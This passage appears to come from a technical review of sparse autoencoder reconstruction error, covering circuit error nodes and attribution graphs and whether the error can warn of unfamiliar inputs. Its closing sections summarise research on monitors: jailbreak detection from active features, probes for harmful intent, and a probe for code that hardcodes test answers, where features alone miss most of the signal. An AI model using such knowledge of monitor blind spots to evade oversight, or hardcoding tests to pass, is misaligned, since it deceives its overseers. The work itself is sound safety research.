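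The researchers then predicted the whole error vector by multiplying the activation x by a fitted matrix B. This splits the error ε(x) into two parts:

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = ε(x) − Bx

The matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the autoencoder. Missing features can produce linear error if they lie in directions that the learned features don't use, because a matrix can then extract them from the activation.

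The autoencoder's errors on learned features are harder to predict with a matrix, because the autoencoder uses thresholds to determine which features are active. Suppose a feature has a true strength of 10 on two inputs. The autoencoder might give it a strength of 8 on the first, but 0 on the second, where interference from other features pushes it below the threshold. The error is then 2 on the first input and 10 on the second.

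However, some of the autoencoder's mistakes are linear. For example, if it made every activation 10% too short, the error would be a tenth of the activation. The reconstructions of the Gemma models' activations were about 10% too short, but the predicted errors pointed in quite different directions from the activations, so this shortening was not the main source of linear error.

### Why the nonlinear part stays constant

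In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear error made up a roughly constant share of the activations' variance as the dictionary grew, if the number of active features stayed the same. The total error shrank mostly because the part that the matrix could predict shrank. For illustration, a small autoencoder might leave 30% of the variance unexplained, with 15% linear and 15% nonlinear, while a large one might leave 20%, with 5% linear and 15% nonlinear. In other layers, the nonlinear share fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, though there were fewer autoencoders to compare.

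Engels and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary includes features that a smaller one misses, which reduces the linear error, but doesn't represent the features they share any better. This is plausible because an autoencoder with the same number of active features must still estimate the same number of strengths at each token.

They tested the idea on data with a known answer, using an autoencoder's reconstructions in place of real activations. They simulated an autoencoder by hiding some of the features, then added noise either to the activations or to the simulated autoencoder's output. Noise in the activations mostly appeared as linear error that remained however many features they restored, while noise in the output mostly appeared as nonlinear error.

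The method did not work on sums of random directions, with 100,000 features in 4,000 dimensions. Hiding features in this data produced nonlinear error even without noise, probably because so many features cannot all have separate directions, which means no matrix can cleanly separate the missing features from the learned ones. Some of the nonlinear error in real models may therefore also come from missing features.

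### Testing the two parts separately

If the linear error consists largely of missing features, a new autoencoder should be able to learn them. Engels and colleagues chose an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on linear error left 54% of its variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. Features from the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability, measured by how well a language model could predict where a feature would activate from a description of it. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are too small to support a clean division between missing features and mistakes.

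Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that the nonlinear error arises because the autoencoder chooses the wrong features or strengths. The experiment kept the dictionary fixed and used a slower but better search to choose the features for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Some of what remains might come from slightly wrong feature directions, or from parts of the activation that are not sums of features.

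Autoencoders trained elsewhere in the network can predict some of the nonlinear error. Their reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream, and of the attention and MLP outputs that feed into the activation, each predicted between 4% and 14% of it. This part of the error is therefore related to features that researchers have already found at other points in the network.

The nonlinear error affects the model's predictions as much as its size would suggest. When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. Even if the nonlinear error contains few undiscovered features, an explanation that omits it loses information that the model uses.

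Larger autoencoders also tend to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small autoencoder's squared error at each token by a single constant predicted a larger one's error well, though less accurately as the difference in size grew. A researcher could therefore save compute by using a small autoencoder to find many of the passages that a larger one will reconstruct badly. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error at each token fell as the dictionary grew, but the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same.

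### Are the errors unusually harmful?

An experiment from March 2024 suggested that reconstruction errors affect a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. It replaced activations in GPT-2 small's residual stream with either the autoencoder's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the true activation. The reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence. A gap remained when the experiment replaced the activation at only one token, so errors accumulating over a passage do not fully explain it. If the errors are systematically harmful, making them smaller may not make an explanation more faithful.

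But a random direction may be too mild a comparison, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore repeated the experiment with more realistic directions. They moved the original activation by the same distance as the reconstruction error, using either the direction between two other real activations or the direction between two artificial ones, generated to match the average and correlations of real activations.

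Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that reconstructions changed the predictions much more than changes in random directions did. But realistic changes generally had effects closer to those of the reconstructions, and in layer 6 the artificial changes had almost exactly the same effect as the reconstructions. The comparison varied considerably between layers, which they could not explain, so the original puzzle is mostly but not completely resolved.

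The reply makes the errors look less strange, but they still disrupt the model about as much as ordinary differences between activations do, and more than random noise of the same size. Later layers therefore respond to much of the autoencoder's error, at least in GPT-2 small, the only model in either experiment.

Lee and Heimersheim also lengthened the errors to see how their effect grew. Some of the autoencoders they tested were trained end-to-end to preserve the model's predictions rather than the activation itself. Moving an activation in the direction of these autoencoders' errors had little effect up to a distance of about 50, but the effect grew rapidly beyond that. For comparison, two real activations in that layer are about 82 apart on average. An error that training has made harmless at its usual size can therefore become harmful if it grows.

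### How many features can a small error hide?

The size of the reconstruction error does not show how many features are missing. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* using artificial activations, each a sum of about 20 features from a known set of 3,200. Some features were active on about 6% of activations and others on about three in a million. The researchers trained four types of autoencoder with the correct number of dictionary entries and average number of active features.

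All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. Autoencoders with about the same reconstruction error can therefore differ about fivefold in how many true features they find.

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features because many combinations of directions add up to nearly the same vector. Korznikov and colleagues saw signs of this in the language model Gemma 2 2B. Autoencoders whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary ones.

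In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a larger artificial dataset, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features overlapped and often occurred together, but every activation was still a sum of single directions, as autoencoders assume. None of the five types of autoencoder they tested performed perfectly. The Matryoshka type, which reconstructs each activation several times using dictionaries of increasing size, matched the true features best but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations well by exploiting accidental overlaps between features, but did not learn the features. Switching to a method with a smaller error can therefore make the explanation worse.

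These autoencoders had only 4,096 dictionary entries, so they could not have learned every feature. The researchers chose this size because autoencoders for language models probably also have fewer entries than the model has features.

### Autoencoders for medical text

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example of such missing features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the boroughs of London, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

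If the error comes from an autoencoder's limited capacity, an autoencoder that covers a narrower subject should miss less. O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These had features for topics such as infectious mononucleosis and the sense of taste. They explained about 15–20% more of the variance than general-purpose autoencoders of the same size from Google's Gemma Scope collection. Their errors were therefore smaller, and a matrix could predict less of them.

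This supports the view that much of the linear error in a general-purpose autoencoder consists of features that it lacked the capacity to learn. But the medical texts all had a similar format, which probably made them easier to reconstruct, so the specialized features may not account for the whole improvement. An autoencoder trained on medical text is also less likely to learn features for other subjects, and the study did not test it on other kinds of text.

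### Massive activations

In many models, a few tokens have activations far larger than the rest, and most of their norm comes from a few entries. These massive activations can make the measured reconstruction error misleadingly high or low.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

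total FVU = w × (FVU along that direction) + (1 − w) × (FVU in all other directions)

Autoencoders reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. When w is close to 1, the second term is small too, even if the autoencoder reconstructs the other directions poorly. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. This 33% error is about 890 times the reported error, which is the share of total variance left unexplained.

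*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) describes the opposite distortion in a related model, Qwen3-8B. Its autoencoders reconstructed massive activations badly. In layers 6 to 15, fewer than one token in a thousand had these activations, but those tokens accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. An average over all tokens would therefore show almost nothing about errors on ordinary text.

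Massive activations also make autoencoders learn misleading features. In several models, Delisle and Tan found that an autoencoder used about 63 of its 64 active features to represent the dominant direction whenever a massive activation occurred. It built that direction from several features whose other components canceled out. Removing one of these features upset the cancellation and greatly increased the model's loss, which made the feature look important. But when they trained another autoencoder on GPT-2 from a different random start, 47 of the 50 features that looked most important had no match in it, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

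One proposed remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterward. This reduced the error in the other directions by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models. Most of the error in those directions, where ordinary autoencoders had missed 12–33% of the variance, therefore has some other cause.

The problem does not undermine the findings on linear and nonlinear error, because those came from the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope autoencoders. Delisle and Tan found that, for these autoencoders, the error measured outside the dominant direction was typically only 2–5% larger than the error measured across all directions.

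### Missing features, faulty tools and unfamiliar inputs

In the Gemma 2 9B autoencoder whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal, roughly half of the error looks like missing features. This estimate could be too high, because the linear error also includes noise-like content that no dictionary would learn. It could also be too low, because missing features that overlap with learned ones may count as nonlinear error. The share is smaller in larger dictionaries, where more of the error is nonlinear.

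These shares describe variance, which, like average loss, barely depends on rare features. An autoencoder could miss many rare features without noticeably changing any of the figures above, and the experiments with artificial data suggest that these are the ones autoencoders tend to miss.

Missing features are the greater concern off-distribution because the network can detect and act on what they represent, and a feature that is rare in the test data may be common in a new setting. Finding such features requires data in which they occur, as the medical autoencoders show.

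Reconstruction error that comes from the autoencoder itself need not involve any undiscovered mechanism in the network. The autoencoder could make larger mistakes on an unfamiliar combination of features even though the network works as usual. The explanation would then be wrong about that input, but a better autoencoder could correct it.

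## How much work does the reconstruction error do inside a circuit?

The size of a reconstruction error does not show how much it contributes to a particular answer. Circuits built from features can help measure that contribution because they include the error as a separate node, so researchers can estimate its effect on the output alongside the features' effects.

### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

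Marks and colleagues build circuits from pairs of inputs with different correct answers, such as a sentence beginning "The teacher" and one beginning "The teachers". They measure performance by the logit difference between the plural and singular verb. They score a node by estimating how much this difference would change if the node took its value from the second sentence while the model processed the first.

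Testing every node separately would take too many runs, so they estimate the effects from the gradient g, which measures how sensitive the logit difference is to each entry of the activation. In the simplest version, the estimates at one point in the network add up exactly:

g · (x′ − x) = Σ (f′ᵢ − fᵢ)(g · vᵢ) + g · (ε′ − ε)

The primes mark values from the second sentence. The left side is the estimated effect of swapping the whole activation, the sum covers the features, and the last term is the error node's score. If the estimated effect on the logit difference is 5 and the features account for 3, the error node accounts for 2. The score measures how much the error contributes, but not what it contains.

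### Why an attribution graph always matches the model

Ameisen and colleagues first tried to do without error nodes. They replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with a cross-layer transcoder and compared the most likely next token in each version. On test prompts that the original model had answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the two versions agreed 50% of the time. Errors built up from layer to layer because each layer received an input that earlier reconstructions had altered.

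Attribution graphs therefore describe a corrected version of the replacement model, called the local replacement model. For one prompt, the researchers run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalization factors and the transcoder's error at every layer and token. They hold the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed and add the recorded errors back as constants. On that prompt, every activation and logit matches the original model's exactly.

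Error nodes guarantee by arithmetic that the graph matches the original model, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. If an MLP writes 10 in some direction and the features supply 6, the error node supplies 4. If a much worse dictionary supplied −3, the error node would supply 13 and the graph would match just as well. On another prompt the recorded error would be wrong, and finding the right one requires running the original model again. Lindsey and colleagues call the replacement model "local" for this reason. Error nodes also have no incoming edges, so tracing an answer backward stops at them.

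Holding the errors constant causes another problem. Changing a feature in the real model also changes the errors in later layers, but in the local replacement model they stay the same. When Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes to both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the mismatch grew considerably over further layers. The graphs did better at ranking connections. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature.

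### How much of a graph avoids the errors

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on features and how much on errors. Both start with the contributions each node receives from earlier nodes. They divide the absolute size of each contribution by the node's total, so that the shares add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it.

The completeness score is the share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the graph and weighted by each node's influence on the answer. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to error nodes.

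The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. If a tenth of every node's input comes from errors, completeness is 90%, but a five-step path is free of errors only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

In one example graph, made with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million features, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With per-layer transcoders of the same total size, completeness was still 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37. Longer paths probably explain most of this drop. A cross-layer feature can write directly to every later layer, which on another prompt cut the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Since 0.80 to the power of 2.3 is about 0.60, and 0.78 to the power of 3.7 is about 0.40, similar path lengths here would roughly produce the reported replacement scores.

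Shorter paths are not always more accurate. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into a few early features. If the original model does work through those layers step by step, the cross-layer transcoder's graph omits real steps, even though it has fewer errors.

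Researchers prune the less influential nodes from a graph before presenting it, so the diagrams people read are less complete than the full graphs. Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors when scoring completeness. Their graph for a prompt about an acronym scored 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the 55 nodes left by the default pruning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also prunes its graphs, keeping only enough nodes to account for 80% of the total influence.

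These graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ameisen and colleagues were not surprised that error nodes dominated the graph for the scrambled malware request, since a transcoder is likely to do badly on text so unusual. The problem extends beyond strange prompts. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by researchers at five organizations, reports that error nodes are in many cases too prevalent for the researchers to trace the important circuits.

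### Newer transcoders and larger models

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, measured both scores on Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with about eight billion parameters. They trained four cross-layer transcoders that differ in how they choose which features are active, and averaged the scores over 100 prompts.

| How the transcoder chooses active features | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
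|---|---|---|---|---|
| A learned threshold for each feature | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| The strongest 10 in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| The strongest across all layers and many tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| The strongest 360 across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Even in the best case, 38% of the influence on the answer started at error nodes, although the prompts came from the same mixture of text as the transcoders' training data. The researchers kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, and left out the most predictable ones. The middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct. When every layer had the same number of active features, more than 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 remained unexplained, compared with less than 4% in the last layer.

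The transcoder with the largest reconstruction error had the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its 452 active features, which offer more paths around the errors. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the number of active features fixed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* points out that a graph containing every neuron of the original MLPs would have a replacement score of 1 but would be far too large to read.

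Reconstruction error, replacement score and the match between outputs can also move in different directions:

- The researchers behind *The Circuits Research Landscape* fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 so that the model's predictions would change less when the transcoders replaced its MLPs. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20 nats, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.
- In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, the most active neurons, with a small trained correction, preserved the predictions of Gemma 3 4B better than transcoders did, yet left more variance unexplained. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on behavior.
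- *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) studied features that describe whole turns of a conversation. These did better on completeness and replacement than single-token features averaged over a turn, although their autoencoder's reconstruction error per token was slightly larger (0.167 compared with 0.162).

A high replacement score can also overstate how much a graph explains, because any path through features counts as explained, even if the features have no clear counterpart in the network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* trained transcoders from different random starts. Features that reappeared in another run accounted for 30% of all feature activations when the transcoders had 32,000 features, but only 14% when they had a million.

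The scores also leave out attention. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose answer "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the choice to a feature that marks text following "(b)". It did not show how the model recognized 1945 as the correct year, a step that depended on attention.

The scores add absolute values, so error contributions of +5 and −5 to the same feature count as 10 even though they cancel. A replacement score of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean the model would lose 40% of its performance without the errors. Measuring that loss requires removing the errors.

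### Removing the errors from a circuit for verb agreement

Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025) did this in *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a project from the AI Safety Camp research program. They studied how Gemma 2 2B completes phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The next verb has to agree with the first noun, here "girls", even in phrases where the nearer noun differs in number. They followed Marks and colleagues' general method, using published autoencoders for the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs.

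They first found that the usual average made their circuits look better than they were. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.833, but this included extreme scores from sentences where the full model barely preferred either verb, which made the denominator small. When they kept only sentences on which the model's logit difference exceeded 4 (odds of about 55 to 1), about a third of the 50,538 sentences remained and the mean fell to 0.526.

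Few sentences scored near that mean. The circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest, even though the model itself was confident on all of them. Kutsyk and colleagues chose the nodes with a simpler estimate, which is partly why they do not present this as a refutation of Marks and colleagues.

The researchers ran all their error-node experiments on the filtered sentences. Replacing the errors of the MLP and attention outputs with their averages did limited damage to the model's performance, but the researchers write that doing the same in the residual stream "completely destroys" it. Some difference is expected, because the residual stream combines the outputs of all the earlier layers.

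No single error node was responsible. Faithfulness stayed between 0.8 and 1 when the researchers ablated the errors of a few neighboring layers before layer 10, but fell to 0.3 when they ablated the errors of all eight layers from 11 to 18. Across eight-layer windows, removing the errors did much more damage than removing a set of features with a larger total estimated effect. Other parts of the model can compensate for a small ablation, so the mild results for a few layers may understate how much those errors normally contribute.

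### Restoring the features

Kutsyk and colleagues suspected that the errors contained intermediate results of the computation. The circuit had a feature for a plural subject in layer 18, and in earlier layers, error nodes were strongly connected to one another but only weakly to ordinary features. If the errors matter only because they help compute that feature, then restoring it should undo the damage caused by removing the errors.

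The test had three steps:

1. Replace the residual stream's errors at the last token with their averages in all but the final two layers. Faithfulness falls to 0.13.
2. Choose a range of later layers and set their most important features back to the values they had in the undamaged model.
3. Measure faithfulness again.

Restoring the plural feature alone was not enough, but restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.9, depending on the details of the ablation. Most of what the errors contributed to the answer seems to pass through features the autoencoders had already found, so the circuit contains the result of the hidden computation but not the steps that produced it.

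The researchers favor cross-layer superposition as the explanation, meaning that several layers each write part of a feature. An autoencoder trained on one layer's residual stream can detect the complete feature, but the partial versions in earlier layers may not be among its features, so they end up in the error.

The errors may instead contain ordinary features that the autoencoders failed to learn. Kutsyk and colleagues find this less likely because about twelve autoencoders in a row would have had to miss features for something as common as verb agreement. The errors might also contain older, partly redundant mechanisms left over from training, although removing the errors does more damage than one would expect if these were only backups.

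The restoration experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because any of these kinds of features could feed into the restored ones. The researchers hoped to test their idea with crosscoders, dictionaries whose features can span several layers, but too many features in the ones they trained never activated. The scores for cross-layer transcoders offer indirect evidence. Letting features write to several layers raises the replacement score, as expected if cross-layer superposition occurs, but the 38% that remained in Qwen3-8B-Base suggests that computation spread over layers is only part of the cause. That comparison involves a different model and tool, though.

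### Are the later layers just receiving abnormal inputs?

A reader of the study proposed a less interesting explanation. Removing the error from an activation leaves a sum of features that the network never produces by itself. Later layers might fail simply because this input is abnormal, even if the error contained no information about the sentence. The reader suggested repeating the restoration experiment with the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. If only the nonlinear part mattered, the errors might just keep the activations normal.

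Some evidence supports this objection. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (2024) found that reconstructions disturb GPT-2 small's predictions more than random changes of the same size. In the verb circuit, replacing errors with zeros did more damage than replacing them with their averages, which fits the objection because zeros should produce more abnormal activations. Kutsyk and colleagues instead take the extra damage as a rough sign that the errors hold information common to all sentences in the task, which an average preserves and a zero removes. When they restored 100 features in layers 16 to 19, faithfulness returned to 1.0 with zeros but recovered less with averages, which is hard to reconcile with the objection.

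One of the researchers replied that the objection was plausible but did not explain what happens when the errors are swapped rather than removed. Replacing the errors in a sentence that has a singular subject with those from a matching sentence that has a plural subject shifts the model toward the plural verb. An abnormal input might make the model less certain, but it would not obviously make the model favor the verb that fits the other sentence. The errors must therefore carry some information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The reader agreed that this made the objection much weaker but noted that both effects could be present.

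The reply shows that the errors contain relevant information, but not that they contain an undiscovered mechanism. If the autoencoder detects a plural subject but consistently underestimates the feature's strength, the missing part goes into the error. Swapping errors between sentences then moves the answer toward the other verb, even though the feature is already in the dictionary. The restoration results are also compatible with this explanation, since they show that the damage occurs largely through known features.

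Other experiments in the study have the same ambiguity. Simple classifiers could extract facts from the errors, such as whether a statement about a city was true. They initially seemed to work better on the errors than on the whole residual stream, but that advantage disappeared with a more suitable training method. Neither side has run the proposed test on the two parts of the error.

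## Does the reconstruction error grow on unfamiliar inputs, and can it serve as a warning?

A monitor can compute the reconstruction error on every new input, even when nobody knows how the model should respond. The error could serve as a warning if it grew whenever an explanation stopped applying. That would require the error to grow on unfamiliar inputs, and the errors that matter to be larger than the rest.

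### Typos in a model that had never seen one

It is hard to know which inputs are unfamiliar to a large language model, because its training data covers so much. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided this problem by training a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 only on simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how a word split into tokens. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the model's residual stream, using the same stories.

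Researchers added typos to new stories by swapping neighboring letters, hitting a nearby key or changing the capitalization. The number of different features active during a story rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active in layer 6.

Suresh and colleagues combine this effect with the reconstruction error in an energy score:

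energy = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ fᵢ × log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error divided by s, the median error on the autoencoder's training data. The second term measures how surprising the active features are, where fᵢ is the strength of feature i and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which it activates. With natural logarithms, a feature of strength 1 adds 4.6 if it activates on 1% of training examples and nothing if it activates on half.

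The average score in layer 6 was 527.9 on clean stories and 568.7 on the same stories with typos in half the words. We can learn almost nothing about the reconstruction error from these figures. By definition, the error term is 1 on a token with the median error, so the features must account for nearly all of a score of 528, unless a few tokens have very large errors. Doubling the error from its median would add only 1 point, and the error would have to reach about 42 times its median to produce the whole rise of 40.8 points. Suresh and colleagues write that their formula puts the two terms on a similar scale, but the scores don't fit that unless their code differs from the printed formula.

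The paper reports that the reconstruction error, taken alone, rose with typos and on Shakespeare and modern poetry, but it does not report by how much. The average energy scores were 600.4 for Shakespeare and 558.0 for modern poetry.

Whether the error rises or falls on unfamiliar inputs depends on how researchers measure it. The energy score divides the error by a constant, so it doesn't adjust for the size of the activation. If an unfamiliar input halves the activation and the autoencoder still misses the same share of it, the squared error falls to a quarter of its usual value. Activations do shrink on unfamiliar inputs in some image networks, so a monitor should track both the raw error and the share of the activation that the autoencoder misses.

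The energy score did well as a detector. The table shows its AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen story with typos scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average, giving more weight to directions in which familiar activations vary little. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token.

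| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.2% | 98.2% |
| Entropy | 57.3% | 78.4% |

Autoencoders trained from different random starts gave nearly identical results, although their individual features differed. The comparison supports counting surprising features to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it does not show whether the reconstruction error alone would detect them.

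### Typos and jailbreaks in Llama

Suresh and colleagues repeated the typo experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, using an existing autoencoder for layer 19. Typos in 80% of the words raised the average energy score on the stories from 771.8 to 858.9. The scores of clean and misspelled stories overlapped more than they had with the small model, probably because Llama had seen many typos in training.

Typos also made Llama less accurate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With typos in 5% of the words, its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and more features became active. The researchers believe the extra features are spurious and interfere with its performance, but the two changes occurring together does not show that one caused the other. On a version of the test designed to exclude questions the model might have memorized, typos in 75% of the words lowered accuracy only from 53.7%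 to 46.3%. Some of the sharp drop on the original test may therefore come from typos disrupting the model's recall of memorized questions.

The jailbreak experiment used 9,938 prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, and Llama complied with 46% of them. The researchers picked the 100 features most correlated with success and counted how many were active on the last token of each prompt. The average was 10.2 for successful jailbreaks and 5.3 for unsuccessful ones. Some of that gap comes from selecting features that correlate with success, but successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall. A classifier that used only the count of additional active features separated successful from unsuccessful jailbreaks with 67.8% accuracy. That is better than chance but too weak to serve as a warning, and the classifier doesn't use the reconstruction error.

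The researchers also fine-tuned Llama so that successful jailbreaks produced feature strengths closer to those of unsuccessful ones. On new prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on MMLU. The features are therefore a useful training target, whether or not their number is a good warning.

### Detectors built from autoencoders

Detecting anomalies by reconstruction error is an old technique, but it normally uses an autoencoder trained for that purpose. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains an ordinary autoencoder on safe inputs only, to reconstruct safety-related measurements from a model's layers, and treats a high error as a sign of a possible attack. An autoencoder built to explain a language model is instead trained on data that is as broad as possible. That data may include attacks,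 in which case the autoencoder could reconstruct them well.

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used the features instead of the error. They trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of an image classifier and computed the average feature pattern for each class, such as one breed of dog. For each layer, their detector computes the cosine similarity between a new image's features and the average for the predicted class. It then averages the similarities across layers and flags images with a low score.

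They compared this detector, called SAID, with seven standard ones on two image classifiers, a vision transformer and ResNet-50. The table shows averages over eight sets of images unlike those in the training classes. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its cutoff is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Detector | Transformer: AUROC | Transformer: missed | ResNet-50: AUROC | ResNet-50: missed |
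|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAID | 92.4% | 26.4% | 89.6% | 30.5% |
| Virtual-logit matching | 89.3% | 36.0% | 89.3% | 29.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.4% | 35.2% | 74.0% | 57.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.0% | 35.8% | 85.6% | 40.3% |
| Stored patterns (SHE) | 88.9% | 33.9% | 87.5% | 42.7% |
| Nearest neighbors | 87.4% | 37.1% | 87.2% | 34.1% |
| Largest logit | 75.3% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 40.3% |
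| Energy of the logits | 70.8% | 90.5% | 87.1% | 40.0% |

SAID has a clear advantage on the transformer but almost none on ResNet-50. Of these methods, virtual-logit matching is the closest to a test of reconstruction error, because it measures the part of an activation outside the main directions of variation and compares it with the logits. It is competitive on both networks, so the size of a remainder can help show whether an image is unfamiliar.

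All the averages include easy cases such as handwritten digits. On the hardest dataset, SSB-Hard, SAID missed 84% of the unfamiliar images on the transformer. Artificially corrupted images stood out most in earlier layers, while some other unfamiliar images stood out most in the last layer, so a detector that uses only one layer could miss some kinds of change. Karmacharya and colleagues tested only image models.

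### What a probe loses off-distribution

A warning system could also detect something specific, such as harmful intent. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could improve such probes. They expected a probe that used only a few features to ignore accidental patterns in its training data and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

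Probes were trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The test on unfamiliar inputs used other datasets, new jailbreaks, and harmless requests containing harmful-looking text, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

A probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 100% on familiar prompts and about 99.9% on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used only a few features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

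In a more direct test of the reconstruction error, the researchers trained one probe on the raw activations and another on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which differ from the activations only by that error. Using the reconstructions lowered the AUROC by 0.18 percentage points on familiar test prompts and by 4.8 points, about 27 times as much, on unfamiliar ones. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on conversations reduced the drop on unfamiliar prompts only to 3.9 points.

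Information that seemed unnecessary on familiar prompts therefore mattered on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction loses relevant information. But the reconstruction might still contain that information, and the probe might miss it because training on familiar prompts taught it to rely on the wrong part of the reconstruction. Training a probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would help show which explanation is right. The experiment also measures only what a probe can read, which may differ from what the model uses to choose its answer.

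*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a larger loss in a probe for cheating on programming tasks. The probe distinguished correct code from code that simply hardcodes the answers to the visible tests. Since a linear probe multiplies the activation by fixed weights w, its output splits exactly:

w · x = w · x̂ + w · ε

The reconstruction error accounted for 74% of the difference in the probe's output between the two kinds of code, and the reconstruction accounted for 26%. Ablating the 50 features that seemed most important changed 32.7% of the probe's decisions on reconstructions but only 2.1% on the original activations. A monitor that used only the features would have missed most of this probe's signal.

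### Replies to the DeepMind comparison

Sam Marks, lead author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, argued that the results for small sets of features do not test whether autoencoders are complete. Even if an autoencoder broke activations into understandable features with nothing missing, a probe limited to a few of them might not generalize better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is a question about classification in general.

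One of the DeepMind researchers replied that harmful intent is a concept people care about, and that such a large gap implies a failure to find the right concepts. They added that they had lost confidence in autoencoders because of many results, not just this one. Marks's objection holds for the probes with few features, but not for the probe on reconstructions. If the reconstruction were missing nothing, it would equal the activation, and probes on the two would perform identically.

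Marks thinks a fairer test would have people use their understanding to choose which features a probe may use. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did something similar, using features that the researchers had linked to refusal. After training on plain harmful and harmless requests, a probe on these features recognized disguised harmful requests better than a probe on raw activations.

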